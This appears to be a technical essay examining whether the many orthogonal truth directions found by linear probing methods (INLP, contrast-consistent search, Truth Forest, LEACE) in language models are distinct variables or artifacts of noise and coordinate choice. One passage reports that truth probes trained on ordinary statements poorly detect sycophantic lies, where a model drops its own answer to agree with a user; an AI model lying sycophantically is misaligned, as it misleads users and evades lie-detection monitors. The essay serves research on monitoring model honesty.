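# Are the many truth directions found in language models real features or artifacts of the search?

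## What is a truth direction, and what would make two of them distinct?

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. A truth direction is a direction in the space of those numbers along which true statements tend to lie towards one end and false statements towards the other. Researchers first looked for a single such direction in each model, but later found many. If they remove one direction and search again, they often find another that also separates true statements from false ones. These directions might reflect several separate quantities inside the model, one quantity that the search keeps finding, or accidents of the training sentences and the choice of axes.

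Psychologists have argued over a very similar problem since the early twentieth century. They give people many tests, summarise the scores with a few "factors", and then disagree about whether the factors exist in the people or only in the summary. Much of the mathematics and some of the mistakes carry over to language models.

### Activations, statements and probes

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds a vector of d numbers for every token, called an activation and written h. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and d = 4096, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 320 activations with 4,096 coordinates each. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token, often a full stop, because only that activation can depend on the whole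 sentence (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*).

Many of the sentences used in this field come from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). One of its datasets contains statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" (true) and "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false). Each city appears once with the right country and once with a wrong one. Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Other datasets negate the city statements with "not", translate Spanish words ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", false) or compare numbers ("Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", true).

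A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation h's coordinates, w·h, and classifies the statement as true if the sum passes a threshold. The weight vector w is the probe direction. Its length matters little, since doubling both the weights and the threshold leaves every classification unchanged.

Two numbers measure how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. Accuracy is the share of statements on the correct side of the threshold, and guessing gives 0.5 when there are equally many true and false statements. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is a perfect ordering, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a perfectly reversed ordering. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain city statements and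 tested them on negated ones, and the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. Those probes had detected something that goes with truth in plain statements like "Paris is in France" and with falsehood in negated ones like "Paris is not in France".

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe with 4,096 free weights could find a truth direction even in an untrained model, by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe then scored AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on held-out statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probes therefore detect something that training produced, but this test doesn't show whether it is one thing or several.

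### Three ways to get a direction

The simplest method, the mean difference, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. The result, δ = μ₊ − μ₋, points from the centre of the false statements' activations to the centre of the true statements' activations.

Logistic regression instead adjusts w step by step until the scores, converted into probabilities, match the labels as closely as possible.

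The discriminant direction, known in statistics as Fisher's linear discriminant, is w = Σ⁻¹δ. This corrects δ for Σ, the covariance within each class, which measures how the coordinates vary together among the true statements alone and among the false ones alone.

A two-coordinate example shows what the correction does. Suppose that true and false statements differ on average only in the first coordinate, by 1, so δ = (1, 0), and that within each class both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same mean for true and false statements, but it gets a large negative weight because it shares much of the first coordinate's noise, and subtracting it cancels that shared noise. If both classes are Gaussian, the AUROC rises from 0.76 along δ to 0.88 along w. The two directions are 39 degrees apart, although both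 separate true statements from false ones.

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression converges on the discriminant direction when the data are unlimited and come from Gaussian clouds of identical shape. On real data, the directions can differ widely. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used all three recipes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the system or the user when their instructions conflicted. At their best layers, the mean difference reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, logistic regression 0.92 and the discriminant 0.97. Yet the average absolute cosine (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.02 between the mean difference and the discriminant, 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between logistic regression and the discriminant. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have an average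 absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the first pair was barely more aligned than chance. One label, one model and one dataset can therefore yield nearly perpendicular probe directions. The label here was not truth, but none of the three recipes depends on what the label means.

### The single truth direction

Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and argued that sufficiently large models represent the truth of factual statements along a line. Their most persuasive evidence was that probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models, although the two sets of statements share almost no wording or subject matter.

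They also added a probe direction to the model's activations while it processed a false Spanish translation, and measured how far its answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". On their scale, 0 means no movement and 1 means the model treated the false statement like a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, mean-difference directions from the city statements and their negations scored 0.85 for this change and 0.97 for the reverse. Logistic regression directions from the same statements scored 0.33 and 0.52, although they classified statements about equally well.

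Some of Marks and Tegmark's results fit less neatly. In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", and the two kinds of statement shared a direction only in the 70-billion model. They also took a mean-difference direction from non-factual text by contrasting likely with unlikely final words. This direction moved the 13-billion model's answers by 0.70 and 0.54, although probes trained on the same text did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets. They could not explain this, beyond noting that true statements in the Spanish set are also very probable.

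Later checks have upheld the transfer result but narrowed the claims around it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained classifiers on the wording of the statements alone, with no language model involved. On number comparisons these classifiers reached accuracies of 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score within those datasets is weak evidence about the model. But a wording classifier trained on the number comparisons fell to 0.49 on the Spanish translations, where Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.97. Transfer also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones for six topics. The probes beat chance on no topic in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

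The number of truth directions matters for lie detection because a monitor built on one direction can miss falsehoods that show up along another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying together did well on all of them, so the failure of the narrower probes does not show that a shared direction is missing.

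### Three claims in one sentence

"There are several truth directions" can mean that several directions decode the label, that several variables can vary separately, or that the model uses several variables separately. Each claim is stronger than the one before it, and papers easily conflate them.

Several directions can easily decode the same label. In the two-coordinate example, δ, w and every direction between them do, and a space of 4,096 dimensions leaves room for far more. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, looked for the subspace that holds a person's gender in the activations of BERT, an older language model, as it processed short biographies. Two standard methods found different subspaces, and each predicted gender as accurately as the full activations did. After they removed the subspace found by logistic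 regression, much of the information about gender could still be decoded from the rest. They conclude that it can be wrong to speak of "the" subspace for a concept.

Two variables can vary separately only if some inputs change one but not the other. For example, the names are associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first sentence is true. In affirmative statements about cities, truth and association coincide, so a probe trained only on those statements can't distinguish them. Adding negated statements separates the two. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not separate truth from "commonly believed" in the same way, because they chose only uncontroversial statements. Counting directions can't replace finding inputs that separate the variables, because twenty perpendicular directions might all track a single variable.

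The claim that the model uses several variables separately is about how those variables affect later computation. A variable may be perfectly readable but have no influence on the output, or pushing on it may change other things as well. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for features (single quantities computed from the activations) for each concept. Most features responded to only one concept, as one would hope if the concepts were separate. But pushing on the best feature for one concept often changed the others too. Ying and colleagues define truth directions "solely based on encoding" and test causal influence separately.

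A variable in the model is distinct in the full sense if it can vary, and have effects, while the others are held fixed. Perpendicularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for that, and sometimes the method itself produces it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for example, applies Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation to probe directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. This procedure subtracts from each vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. The largest cosine afterwards was 0.069, and the paper treats this as confirmation that orthogonality belongs to the model's own geometry. But Gram–Schmidt yields perpendicular vectors from any set in which no vector is a combination of the others, even if the vectors are nearly parallel. Only cosines taken before the procedure could show whether the probe directions were already close to perpendicular.

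### The common factor model

Psychologists met the same gap between a pattern in measurements and a variable behind it when they tried to explain why school marks correlate. Pupils who do well in one subject tend to do well in others. Charles Spearman attributed this to a general ability, which he called g, and Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, traces the quantitative study of such hidden variables back to him. The common factor model states the idea in one line:

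x = Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of a pupil's p test scores, ξ is a shorter list of m unobserved common factors, and ε is the part of each score specific to that test, including luck on the day. Each entry of the matrix Λ, called a loading, is the weight of one factor in one test's score. In the standard version, the entries of ε are uncorrelated with the factors and with each other, so all correlation between tests comes from ξ.

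A one-factor model of four tests, with scores and factor scaled to variance 1, might have loadings of 0.9 for algebra, 0.8 for geometry, 0.7 for vocabulary and 0.6 for reading. The model implies that the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72 for algebra and geometry and 0.42 for vocabulary and reading. The product of these two correlations must then equal the algebra–vocabulary correlation times the geometry–reading correlation (0.72 × 0.42 = 0.63 × 0.48). Real marks could easily violate this equality, so a one-factor model can fail. With two or more factors, one can also rotate the axes of the factor space and get different loadings with exactly the same fit, as *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) shows algebraically.

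*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents the model as the simplest mathematical form of the requirement that good measures of the same thing should correlate, and more strongly than measures of different things do.

### How far probes resemble factors

The d coordinates of an activation h can replace the scores on p tests. Suppose a truth variable t, equal to +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, shifts h along a fixed vector λ, so that h = λt + ε apart from a constant. If ε has the same mean for true and false statements, the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones is 2λ. Half this difference therefore estimates λ, which is a column of loadings.

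The discriminant direction w corresponds to the weights for estimating a factor from the scores. In the school example, the best linear estimate of g weights each test by its loading divided by its unique variance. Algebra loads 1.5 times as heavily as reading, but its weight in the estimate is about five times as large because so little of the algebra score is noise. Both δ and w are called "truth directions", but δ describes how activations shift with truth, while w describes how to weight coordinates to tell whether a statement is true. This difference is a plausible reason why the mean difference did so much better than logistic regression in Marks and Tegmark's interventions, even though their accuracy was similar.

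The analogy fails in several places, mostly in ways that help people studying language models. Factor analysis extracts factors from correlations alone, without labels, and someone names them afterwards by looking at the loadings. A probe starts from labels, so its direction has a name from the outset. The name can still be wrong, because the labels cannot distinguish truth from anything else that coincides with it in the training sentences, as with association in the city statements. The assumption about ε also fails for language models. What remains of an activation once truth is fixed includes topic, grammar, sentence length and much else, spread over many coordinates at once. These leftovers are correlated, which is why the discriminant correction exists.

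The larger difference is that a researcher can change a language model's activation along a chosen direction and rerun the computation from that point, whereas nobody can raise a pupil's g by one unit, hold everything else constant and repeat the tests. Moran and Aragam explain why this access is valuable. Models with entirely different hidden variables can fit the same observations equally well, so to choose between them researchers must either assume more about the model or collect data under different conditions, for example by intervening. Spearman's successors mostly had to assume more. But an intervention is only as selective as the direction it uses, and pushing along a badly chosen vector changes several variables at once.

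## How do researchers find many orthogonal truth directions?

Ordinary probe training returns one weight vector. To keep the next probe from finding the same direction again, researchers either delete that direction from the activations or limit how much a new probe can overlap with earlier ones. Much of the early case for many truth directions came from such experiments in 2023. The models they used are now old, but the underlying method dates from 2020 and researchers were still using it in 2026.

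### Deleting a direction and searching again

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to strip information such as gender from numerical representations of text. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the label and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (w·h)w. The probe now gives every activation a score of zero. (The vectors with a score of zero form the nullspace of w, hence the name.)
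3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and return to step 2, until no probe beats chance.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the resulting directions are all perpendicular to one another. After the first round, no activation has any component along the first direction, w₁, so any weight the second probe put on w₁ would multiply zero and change no score. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it removes this unused weight and leaves a direction perpendicular to w₁. The argument doesn't depend on the labels, so INLP would return perpendicular directions even for randomly shuffled labels, although those directions would fail on new statements.

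In the earlier two-coordinate example, removing the discriminant direction (1, −0.8) leaves every activation on a line along (0.8, 1). Position on that line still separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.63, so INLP would return two directions. They are perpendicular, but their scores still correlate at 0.28 within each class. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the separating planes of successive probes as "independent", but they are independent only in the geometric sense.

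Their main test used GloVe, which represents each word as one fixed list of numbers. Initially, a linear classifier could tell "male-biased" from "female-biased" words with 100% accuracy. Ten rounds of INLP reduced this to 54.4% and 35 rounds to 49.3%, whereas deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", left it at 80.7%. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. But they had chosen the biased words by how far each lay along one direction, "he" minus "she". Since a label based on a single direction took that many rounds to remove, the number of rounds is a poor measure of how many variables determine a label.

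Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found the same with a one-bit label. Jiang trained small networks with 128-coordinate activations to track whether a string of 0s and 1s had so far contained an odd or even number of 1s. In one architecture, INLP removed 66 directions on average before probes fell to chance. In another, a probe could still predict the bit with 86% accuracy after 100 removals. In larger pretrained models with 768 coordinates, probes fell to chance within 256 removals in only 4 of 16 cases. The number of directions found therefore depends partly on the number of coordinates in the activations.

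Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, applied INLP to activations for correct and incorrect answers. Detection worsened gradually as directions were removed, with the largest drop after the first removal. They note that this pattern fits a one-dimensional mechanism and a multidimensional one equally well. Ying and colleagues collected several accurate directions with a variant of INLP and made a stronger claim, taking them as evidence that general and specialised truth directions coexist.

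### Contrast-consistent search

INLP needs labelled examples, but people may be unable to judge the answers of more capable models. For this reason, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

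For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS takes one activation for the question answered "Yes" and another for the question answered "No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then converts the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each version is true. Training looks for the weights that minimise this loss, averaged over all questions:

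L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, since without it the probe could minimize the loss by outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both assignments against the test labels and kept the more accurate one. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

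### Twenty perpendicular probes

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) tested whether the CCS probe is unique. He used UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict text. For each model, he kept the datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90% accurate.

Roger's procedure, Recursive CCS, runs CCS repeatedly and requires each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. He credits the idea to Nora Belrose. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, accuracy went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. Roger concluded that the models contain many "truth-like features" and that the perpendicular probes use completely different information. Burns had hoped that a few extra bits of information would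 be enough to pick out a model's beliefs from the candidates. Roger objected that combinations of good directions often work too, which increases the number of candidates. Choosing which of 20 directions to include in a sum takes 20 bits, compared with about 4.3 bits for choosing a single direction.

When Roger ran CCS ten times from different random starting points without the perpendicularity rule, it found roughly the same direction each time. He counts a cosine similarity of 0.4 as large, which is fair because random vectors in spaces of 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on extending CCS, describes the method's results as highly variable across runs, datasets and models. The two reports may be compatible, because Roger found the agreement only on datasets where the probes were accurate. On those datasets, CCS tends to find one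 direction, and it finds the other nineteen only when the perpendicularity rule excludes that one.

Roger also measured the accuracy of untrained probes with random weights, which averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. Without the CCS scoring rule, random probes should average 50%, since each weight vector is as likely as its reverse. The rule turns an accuracy of 25% into 75%, but that would raise the score for guessing on 400 questions only to about 52%. True and false answers must therefore already be far enough apart in these activations for a random direction to partly separate them. CCS still did clearly better than the random probes, but on these datasets a later perpendicular probe with 75% accuracy would have done no better than the average random probe.

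The right baseline can also be below 50%. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, and it got every one wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probe for the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55% on the same transfer, which is close to chance but far above the 0% from wording alone.

In a comment on Roger's post, Burns agreed that CCS doesn't find a uniquely good direction but disputed Roger's conclusion. He cared about how many *functionally* different directions there are, and he considered all 20 equivalent if they sort the statements into roughly the same true and false groups. His best guess was that the activations form two well-separated clusters, which many different planes can divide. He leaned towards a single truth-like feature, partly because Roger had also found that deleting the mean difference alone reduced the accuracy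 of both CCS and supervised probes to chance.

The probes' accuracies limit how differently they can sort the statements. Two probes disagree on a yes–no label only where exactly one of them is wrong, so probes with accuracies of 92% and 91% can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 17% of the statements. The actual rate of disagreement is the interesting quantity, but Roger's accuracies don't determine it.

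Another commenter suggested combining the 20 probes, because perpendicular probes should carry nearly uncorrelated information. Roger expected little gain, because a weighted sum of linear probes is itself a linear probe, which training with labels would already have found. He left the experiment to others. His expectation is hard to reconcile with his claim about completely different information. A vote among 20 probes with 91% accuracy would be almost perfect if they made independent errors. So if combining them doesn't help, they mostly make the same errors, as we would expect if Burns's reading is right.

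### Truth Forest

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied the perpendicularity rule to attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information between tokens. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, a probe on the best head reached 83.3% accuracy. Following Roger, they trained a second probe on the same head, perpendicular to the first. It still beat chance, so they inferred that truth lies in a subspace rather than only along a single direction.

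Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Truth Forest*, extended this to several probes per head and used them to steer the model. They trained the probes one after another and added a penalty to the training loss:

loss = classification error + λ Σ |θᵢ·θⱼ| + weight penalty

Here θᵢ is the direction of the i-th probe, and the sum runs over all pairs. With λ = 0.05, the penalty discourages overlap but doesn't prevent it, so the directions are only approximately perpendicular. Chen and colleagues then merged each head's probes into a single vector, weighting the k-th probe by e⁻ᵏ. They added a multiple of that vector to the head's output while the model generated its answers.

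They varied the number of probes and averaged over several steering strengths and numbers of heads. In the table below, "true and informative" is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment". Multiple choice is the share of questions on which the model ranked a truthful answer first. KL divergence measures how much steering changed the model's next-token predictions.

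| Directions | True and informative (%) | True (%) | Multiple choice (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.20 | 43.11 | 20.72 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 38.38 | 51.28 | 22.00 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 41.06 | 52.72 | 23.17 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 38.63 | 51.17 | 23.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 37.53 | 51.31 | 24.19 | 0.44 |

The combined score peaked at three directions and fell almost back to where it started with six, although multiple-choice accuracy kept rising. These changes are hard to attribute to separate aspects of truth. Using three directions also disturbed the model's predictions almost three times as much as using one. Because the weights shrink so quickly, adding a fourth perpendicular probe turns the merged vector by less than three degrees. The experiment pushed each head along only one vector, so it couldn't show that the individual probes have separate effects.

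Other results in the paper weaken the case further. On LLaMA-7B, the perpendicular probes raised the combined score from 29.6% to 36.7%. Training on answers cut off at random points, the paper's other innovation, raised it to 49.7% without the perpendicular probes and to 50.2% with them. A single mean-difference direction from the same cut-off answers reached 63.2%, though it was applied more strongly.

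Chen and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the probes capture complementary features of truth. They plotted true answers by their scores on the different probes and found clusters of answers that only one probe had classified as true. Some clustering is inevitable, because the probes' scores determined both where the answers were plotted and how they were grouped. They also found that the closer two probes were to perpendicular, the less similar the sets of true answers they identified tended to be. That is better evidence, but accuracy fell as the constraints accumulated, and a less accurate probe will share fewer correct classifications with the others even if it measures nothing new.

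### Observations and inferences

If the directions represent separate variables, the score along one must be able to change while the others stay fixed. None of these experiments tested this, yet the researchers drew quite different conclusions from them.

| Search | Observation | Authors' inference |
|---|---|---|
| INLP on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues | Linear accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% over 35 rounds | Dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace |
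| Recursive CCS, Roger | Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 perpendicular probes | The models have many truth-like features, and finding the one that matches their beliefs may be hard |
| One extra perpendicular probe, Li and colleagues | The second probe beat chance | Truth lies in a subspace |
| Truth Forest, Chen and colleagues | Steering worked best with three merged probes, and different probes recognised partly different true answers | The probes may capture complementary features |
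| INLP on correct answers, Cho and colleagues | Detection worsened gradually, most of all at the first removal | One dimension or several could produce this |

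## Can a single variable produce many orthogonal truth directions?

One variable can produce as many perpendicular truth directions as an activation has coordinates when the noise is larger in some directions than in others, as it normally is in a language model. So twenty perpendicular truth directions are not strong evidence for several variables.

### One variable, two directions

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, and that a variable z, equal to +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, shifts both coordinates equally:

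h = z(1, 1) + noise

The noise is Gaussian and independent across the two coordinates, with variance 0.25 in the first and 1 in the second. Nothing else depends on truth, so there is exactly one truth variable.

A probe's accuracy here depends on its separation, which is half the distance between the two class means, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. A separation of 1 gives 84% accuracy, and 2 gives 98%.

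The best probe is the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ, which is proportional to (4, 1). It weights the first coordinate four times as heavily because the noise there has a quarter of the variance. The score 4h₁ + h₂ averages +5 for true statements and −5 for false ones, and its variance is 16 × 0.25 + 1 = 5. The separation is therefore 5/√5 = 2.24, which gives an accuracy of 98.7%.

If a researcher removes this direction, only (1, −4) is left. The score h₁ − 4h₂ averages −3 for true statements and +3 for false ones, with variance 0.25 + 16 = 16.25. With its sign reversed, it classifies 77% of statements correctly. The search has found a second truth direction, perpendicular to the first, although the data contain only one truth variable.

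Removing the mean difference instead leaves only the direction perpendicular to (1, 1), which is (1, −1), and z cancels completely in its score, h₁ − h₂.

| Direction | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), the best probe | 2.24 | 98.7% |
| (1, −4), perpendicular to the best probe | 0.74 | 77.2% |
| (1, 1), the mean difference | 1.79 | 96.3% |
| (1, −1), perpendicular to the mean difference | 0 | 50% |

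The best probe gives less weight to the second coordinate because it is noisier, so the probe's direction differs from the mean difference. Removing that direction therefore leaves part of the mean difference, here 26% of its squared length, which the next probe uses. With equal noise in both coordinates, the best probe would point along the mean difference, (1, 1), and the search would stop after one round.

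The second probe's score also adds no information about z once the first probe's score is known. If true and false statements are equally common, the log odds that a statement with activation h is true are 8h₁ + 2h₂, which is twice the first probe's score. So Roger's description of perpendicular probes as using completely different information is wrong in this case, because all the second score's information about truth is already in the first.

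### From two directions to thousands

The same thing happens with any number of coordinates. Suppose a researcher runs INLP with the discriminant as the probe in every round. The first direction is Σ⁻¹δ. The second is the best probe perpendicular to the first, which is a combination of Σ⁻¹δ and Σ⁻²δ. The third adds a Σ⁻³δ term, and so on. The search ends once δ lies in the span of the directions found so far, because removing those directions leaves no difference between the class means.

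We can choose perpendicular axes along which the noise is uncorrelated. The search lasts exactly as many rounds as there are different noise variances among the axes on which δ has a component. The example had two variances, so the search lasted two rounds. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, no two variances are likely to be exactly equal, so one binary variable could produce 4,096 perpendicular directions. In practice, the weakest of them would be undetectable with a finite number of statements.

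Each round searches a smaller set of vectors than the last, so with unlimited data the accuracy can only fall or stay the same. A single variable would therefore produce a gradual decline like those that Roger and Cho et al. observed.

How gradually the distance between the class means shrinks depends on the angle between each probe and what remains of δ. If the cosine of that angle is c, removing the probe direction reduces the remaining squared distance by a fraction c². With a cosine of 0.2 in every round, each removal leaves 96% of the squared distance, so 0.96²⁰ = 44% remains after 20 rounds, and it takes 113 rounds to fall below 1%.

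Measured cosines can be even smaller. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found an average of 0.07 between the mean difference and logistic regression directions. At that value, 91% of the squared distance would remain after twenty removals. The accuracy of the later probes would also depend on how noisy the remaining directions are, and the early probes tend to use up the less noisy ones.

This account could also be checked against Roger's first two probes. For one variable with Gaussian noise, the correlation within each class between the best probe's score and any other probe's score equals the ratio of their separations. If the 92% probe were the best one available, a perpendicular probe with 91% accuracy would correlate with it at 0.95. The two would disagree on about 4% of the statements, whereas probes with independent errors would disagree on about 16%. CCS doesn't generally find the best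 probe, so the 4% figure is only a guide, but it is well below 16%.

### The same data in different coordinates

The count depends on the noise, so it also depends on the coordinates used to describe the activations. In the example above, doubling the first coordinate makes the two noise variances equal. The best probe then points in the same direction as the mean difference, and the search finds one direction instead of two.

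*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for least-squares probes, with or without a penalty on large weights. The proof takes two independent Gaussian variables, S and N, and labels each item by the sign of S. If the coordinates are (S, N), the first probe finds S. Removing S leaves only N, so the search stops after one round.

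They then mix the coordinates, for example into (S + N, N). This loses no information, because subtracting the second coordinate from the first recovers S. The best probe is now (1, −1), and removing it leaves S + 2N, which has the same sign as S 65% of the time. The search therefore finds a second direction, even though one quantity still generates the label, one linear score still contains all the information in the data about the label, and deleting one well-chosen dimension still removes all of that information.

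Jin and colleagues also tested this with finite samples and a probe trained step by step. The search stopped after one removal in all 20 runs when the coordinates were unmixed, but made at least two removals in all 20 runs at each of five degrees of mixing.

Jin and colleagues also prove that the count doesn't depend on the coordinates if the measure of perpendicularity changes along with them. One such measure uses the covariance of the activations and treats two directions as perpendicular when their scores are uncorrelated. In the first example, the only direction whose score is uncorrelated with that of (4, 1) is (1, −1), which performs at chance, so a search for uncorrelated scores would have stopped after one direction. Jin and colleagues caution that covariance is still a choice of geometry, and that there is no special reason to expect it to reflect meaning.

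Researchers still interpret such counts as a property of the model. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) ran INLP on activations for maths problems with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as an assistant that uses emoji. Suppressing a persona changed Llama-3-8B's behaviour more gradually than Qwen2.5-7B's. They speculate that this is because the persona occupies fewer dimensions in Llama. But different noise in the two models could produce different counts even if each had only one persona variable.

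Malik and ElSherief steered Llama more strongly with the emoji subspace than with a single direction, but the extra dimensions may not be the reason. Scaling the part of Llama's activations inside the subspace lowered the emoji score by 54% or raised it by 71%, depending on the sign of the change, while adding or subtracting a single mean difference changed it by only 17% and 30%. But scaling also multiplies whatever persona signal is already present, whereas the other method adds a fixed amount, and Malik and ElSherief themselves attribute the better results to this difference.

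### Why one projection is enough

INLP may need hundreds of rounds to hide a label that a single projection could hide. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves the theorem behind this. No linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss, if and only if the class means are equal. A loss is convex if the loss on an average of predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and the loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

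The proof has two halves:

- **Equal means make every linear probe useless.** Replace each score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this can't increase the average loss. But a linear probe's average score depends only on the class mean, so if the means are equal, every statement now has the same score. A constant prediction therefore does at least as well as the original probe.
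- **Unequal means make some linear probe useful.** Start with the best constant prediction, with all weights at zero, and let p be the share of true statements. The slope of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)δ. Unless δ is zero, a small step along δ lowers the loss, so the constant was not the best linear probe.

For a true/false label, deleting the single direction δ is therefore enough. The LEACE method does this with the smallest average change to the activations. It rescales them so that all directions have equal variance, deletes one direction, and then undoes the rescaling.

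A label with k possible values has at most k − 1 independent differences between class means. Belrose and colleagues tested this on BERT with 18 parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and afterward a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

The theorem explains why the accuracy of probes trained with labels fell to chance when Roger deleted the mean difference. It guarantees this failure only on the statements used to compute the means, so such an experiment is informative only if it also tests the probes on new statements.

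Roger's conclusion that one direction contains all the linearly available information about truth is slightly too strong. In the first example, deleting (1, 1) removes all linear information about z, but the score along (1, 1) classifies only 96.3% of statements correctly, compared with 98.7% for the best probe. Deleting a direction can remove more information than the score along it contains, because other probes can no longer combine that direction with others.

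The same distinction matters for *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026). Vicidomini took pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the main direction along which the two activations in a pair differ. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, this direction had an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts, while a full probe, which can use all coordinates, reached 0.989. Across 14 models and a harder set of facts, the full probe's advantage ranged from 0.007 to 0.150. Vicidomini interprets this advantage as a sign that truth occupies more dimensions when a model doesn't know the facts. But correcting for correlated noise can produce such an advantage with only one variable present. In the earlier example with δ = (1, 0), the advantage was 0.12, and most of the advantages he measured are no larger than that.

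### Tests of single projections, and two caveats

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) repeats Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on gender in GloVe word vectors, using a single projection along the difference between the class means. A linear classifier's accuracy fell to 50.6%, which INLP reached only after 14 rounds. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace.

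Haghighatkhah and colleagues also asked whether the later INLP rounds removed subtler traces of gender. Over 35 rounds, the correlation between word-vector similarities and people's similarity ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Most of the rise came between rounds 8 and 14, when little linear information about gender was left. When they instead made one projection along the mean difference and then 34 along random directions, the correlation averaged 0.478, almost the same. They concluded that the improvement came from reducing the number of dimensions, regardless of whether the directions were related to gender.

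A few extreme points can spoil a single projection by pulling a class mean away from where most of the class lies. They can also make average loss, which the theorem concerns, differ from accuracy and AUROC, the usual measures of a probe, because those two ignore how extreme a score is.

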